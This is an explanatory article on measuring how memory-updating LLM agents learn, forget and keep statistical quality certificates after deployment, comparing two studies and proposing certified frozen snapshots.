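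For HumanEval and the MMLU-Pro subjects, Dong and colleagues held out the last part of the benchmark, which may differ from the rest. Choosing the held-out tasks at random would reduce this risk.

They also tracked how the scores changed over time. The peak-to-end drop is the highest value of the running average minus its final value, and the minimum-to-end recovery is the final value minus the lowest. With Agent Workflow Memory, the running average on ALFWorld peaked at 100% and ended at 51.4%. An easy start to the sequence could cause a similar drop, so these measures are most useful alongside the running average for an agent without memory.

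The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy on held-out tasks over the course of the stream. For G-Memory on APIBench, the line fell by 6.4 points from start to finish. With several designs, an intermediate snapshot did better than the final one. Developers who keep the best snapshot would need to confirm the choice on new tasks, as with any reused test split.

Memory also made the agents use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. G-Memory used about 13 times as many as the agent without memory, and a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet used about 36 times as many.

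### Telling forgetting from noise

Developers can also retest old tasks to see how later lessons affect performance. Dong and colleagues measure this in two ways. Backward transfer is the average change in success on a task after a given number of further memory updates. Forgetting is the gap between the best result on a task so far and the latest one. If an agent fails a task, solves it ten updates later and fails it again after thirty, its backward transfer over the thirty updates is zero, but its forgetting is one.

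When an agent retried a task right after storing it and its feedback, success often rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. This suggests that many updates record what happened without extracting a usable lesson. Over longer periods, backward transfer fluctuated or faded, and forgetting generally increased.

Some of the increase in forgetting could be noise. Suppose an agent without memory has a 50% chance of solving a certain kind of task on each attempt. If researchers test it twice on each of these tasks, it will pass the first test and fail the second on about 25% of them. If they test it five times, it will fail the last test after passing at least one earlier test on about 47%. Measured forgetting therefore rises with the number of tests, even for an agent without memory.

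Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the same tests to an agent that never updates its memory and subtracting its results from the learning agent's. In their trading experiments, this baseline agent scored lower on a retest 23.6% of the time. Without the comparison, a reader might have mistaken those drops for forgetting.

The two studies ask overlapping questions in different ways:

| Question | Dong and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
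|---|---|---|
| Does learning help with new tasks? | Held-out accuracy at each checkpoint, and its trend | Gain over the baseline on similar episodes and on altered ones |
| Does the agent keep what it learned? | Gap between the best and latest results on old tasks | Loss after three unrelated lessons, minus the baseline's loss |
| Do later lessons help with old tasks? | Backward transfer | Average change on retested episodes |
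| Can the agent drop an outdated rule? | Not tested | Improvement after one or two examples of a changed rule |
| Is the stored memory responsible? | Not tested | Score with the memory on, minus the score with it off |

Lin and colleagues built three kinds of stream to answer these questions separately. Each stream gives the agent five chances to learn. The first kind repeats one type of market. In the second, the agent learns about one market and then about three unrelated ones. In the third, a relationship that held for three episodes changes for the last two. The benchmark has 1,800 streams in total.

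The agents often learned something narrower than the general skill. SkillOpt, which revises a document of instructions, scored 0.76 above the baseline on similar held-out episodes, in the benchmark's own units, but 0.27 below it when the researchers also changed how the market information looked or who the other traders were. SkillBoost, which is designed to limit overfitting, scored 1.60 and 0.54 above the baseline on the same two tests. Turning off SkillBoost's memory lowered its held-out score by 1.24, which is good evidence that the stored instructions produced much of the gain.

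Averages also hid rare but serious losses. SkillOpt's score fell on 20.8% of retests, slightly less often than the baseline's, but when it fell, the average loss was 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. A developer who counted only how often the agent got worse would have missed the larger losses.

No method reliably replaced an outdated rule. A memory that stores rules based on single episodes improved the most on average after two examples of a changed market, but it did worse than the baseline on ordinary held-out episodes. None of the improvements in this part of the study was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A frozen test can't measure how well an agent replaces outdated rules, because the agent has no chance to revise them.

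### What happens to a certificate after deployment?

CP-Agent's certificate covers only the agent with M*, so it no longer applies once the deployed agent saves its first new lesson. Developers can restore M* to get the guarantee back, but they lose the benefit of the new lessons.

Testers can sometimes put an upper limit on the harm a single lesson can do. A bad general lesson could affect every problem, but a new lesson about shortest paths should affect only problems for which the agent retrieves lessons from that category. Suppose these are 3% of all problems and the agent works exactly as before on the rest. As with drift, the worst case is a false admission on every affected problem, which adds 3 percentage points to the upper bound, raising it from 4.5% to 7.5%.

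Developers can estimate the 3% without verdicts by checking what the agent retrieves on a large set of problems. But the allowances add up. Once the agent has new lessons in many categories, or even one new general lesson, the bound is too loose to be useful.

The alternative is to freeze a copy of the agent's current memory and certify that copy on new problems, because the old problems are no longer a valid test once the agent or its developers have learned from them.

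The number of fresh problems needed depends on how strong a guarantee the developers want. The table shows how many are needed to establish an upper bound on false admissions if the agent makes none. A single bound with a 5% chance of error needs far fewer problems than one with the 0.05% chance that CP-Agent allows.

| Upper bound on false admissions | Problems needed, 5% error allowance | Problems needed, 0.05% error allowance |
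|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 2% | 149 | 377 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

Running CP-Agent on 166 problems costs less than $6, at 3.5 cents per problem, but new problems are scarce. CP-Agent's calibration and test splits each used a full three months of new problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, so renewing one split every three months would use up all of them. Outside programming contests, developers may also have to pay people to judge the answers.

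Frequent renewal also creates more chances for error. If each certificate has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of four is wrong can be as high as 40%. Developers who want to keep that chance to 10% for the whole year can allow each certificate a 2.5% chance of error. For a clean record on 166 problems, this raises the upper bound on false admissions from 4.5% to 5.3%, a small drawback compared with the effort of finding the problems.

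### Releasing only tested snapshots

If an agent writes to its memory every day, a certificate will be out of date before the developers finish calculating it. The developers can avoid this by keeping two copies of the agent. Users get a frozen, certified snapshot, while the other copy learns from the logged experience. When the learning copy seems better, the developers freeze it, certify it on fresh problems and release it as the next snapshot.

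Developers can then use each problem first to test the agent and later to teach it. Suppose they certify a snapshot on problems from January to March. After recording the verdicts, they let the learning copy study those problems, freeze it, and certify the new snapshot on problems from April to June. This applies the rule of online evaluation, testing on each problem before learning from it, to whole quarters. As with any split by date, the mix of problems may change from one quarter to the next.

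Testing before release doesn't guarantee that developers will pick the right updates. Lin and colleagues compared an open rule for accepting updates with a stricter one that checked candidates for improvements and losses. The stricter rule halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. It made the agent more stable mainly by accepting fewer changes. Under both rules, the results used to choose an update agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time.

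Waiting for a tested snapshot would defeat the purpose of some agents' memory. A personal assistant should remember a correction the next day, and no single user will supply 166 judged problems for every update. Developers could let such an agent keep writing to its memory while people judge a random sample of its tasks. If the tasks come independently from one source, 167 judgments would give a lower bound on the agent's average ability over that period, 9.5 points below its observed success rate. Developers could then notice a broad decline, but they could still miss a harmful lesson saved the day before.
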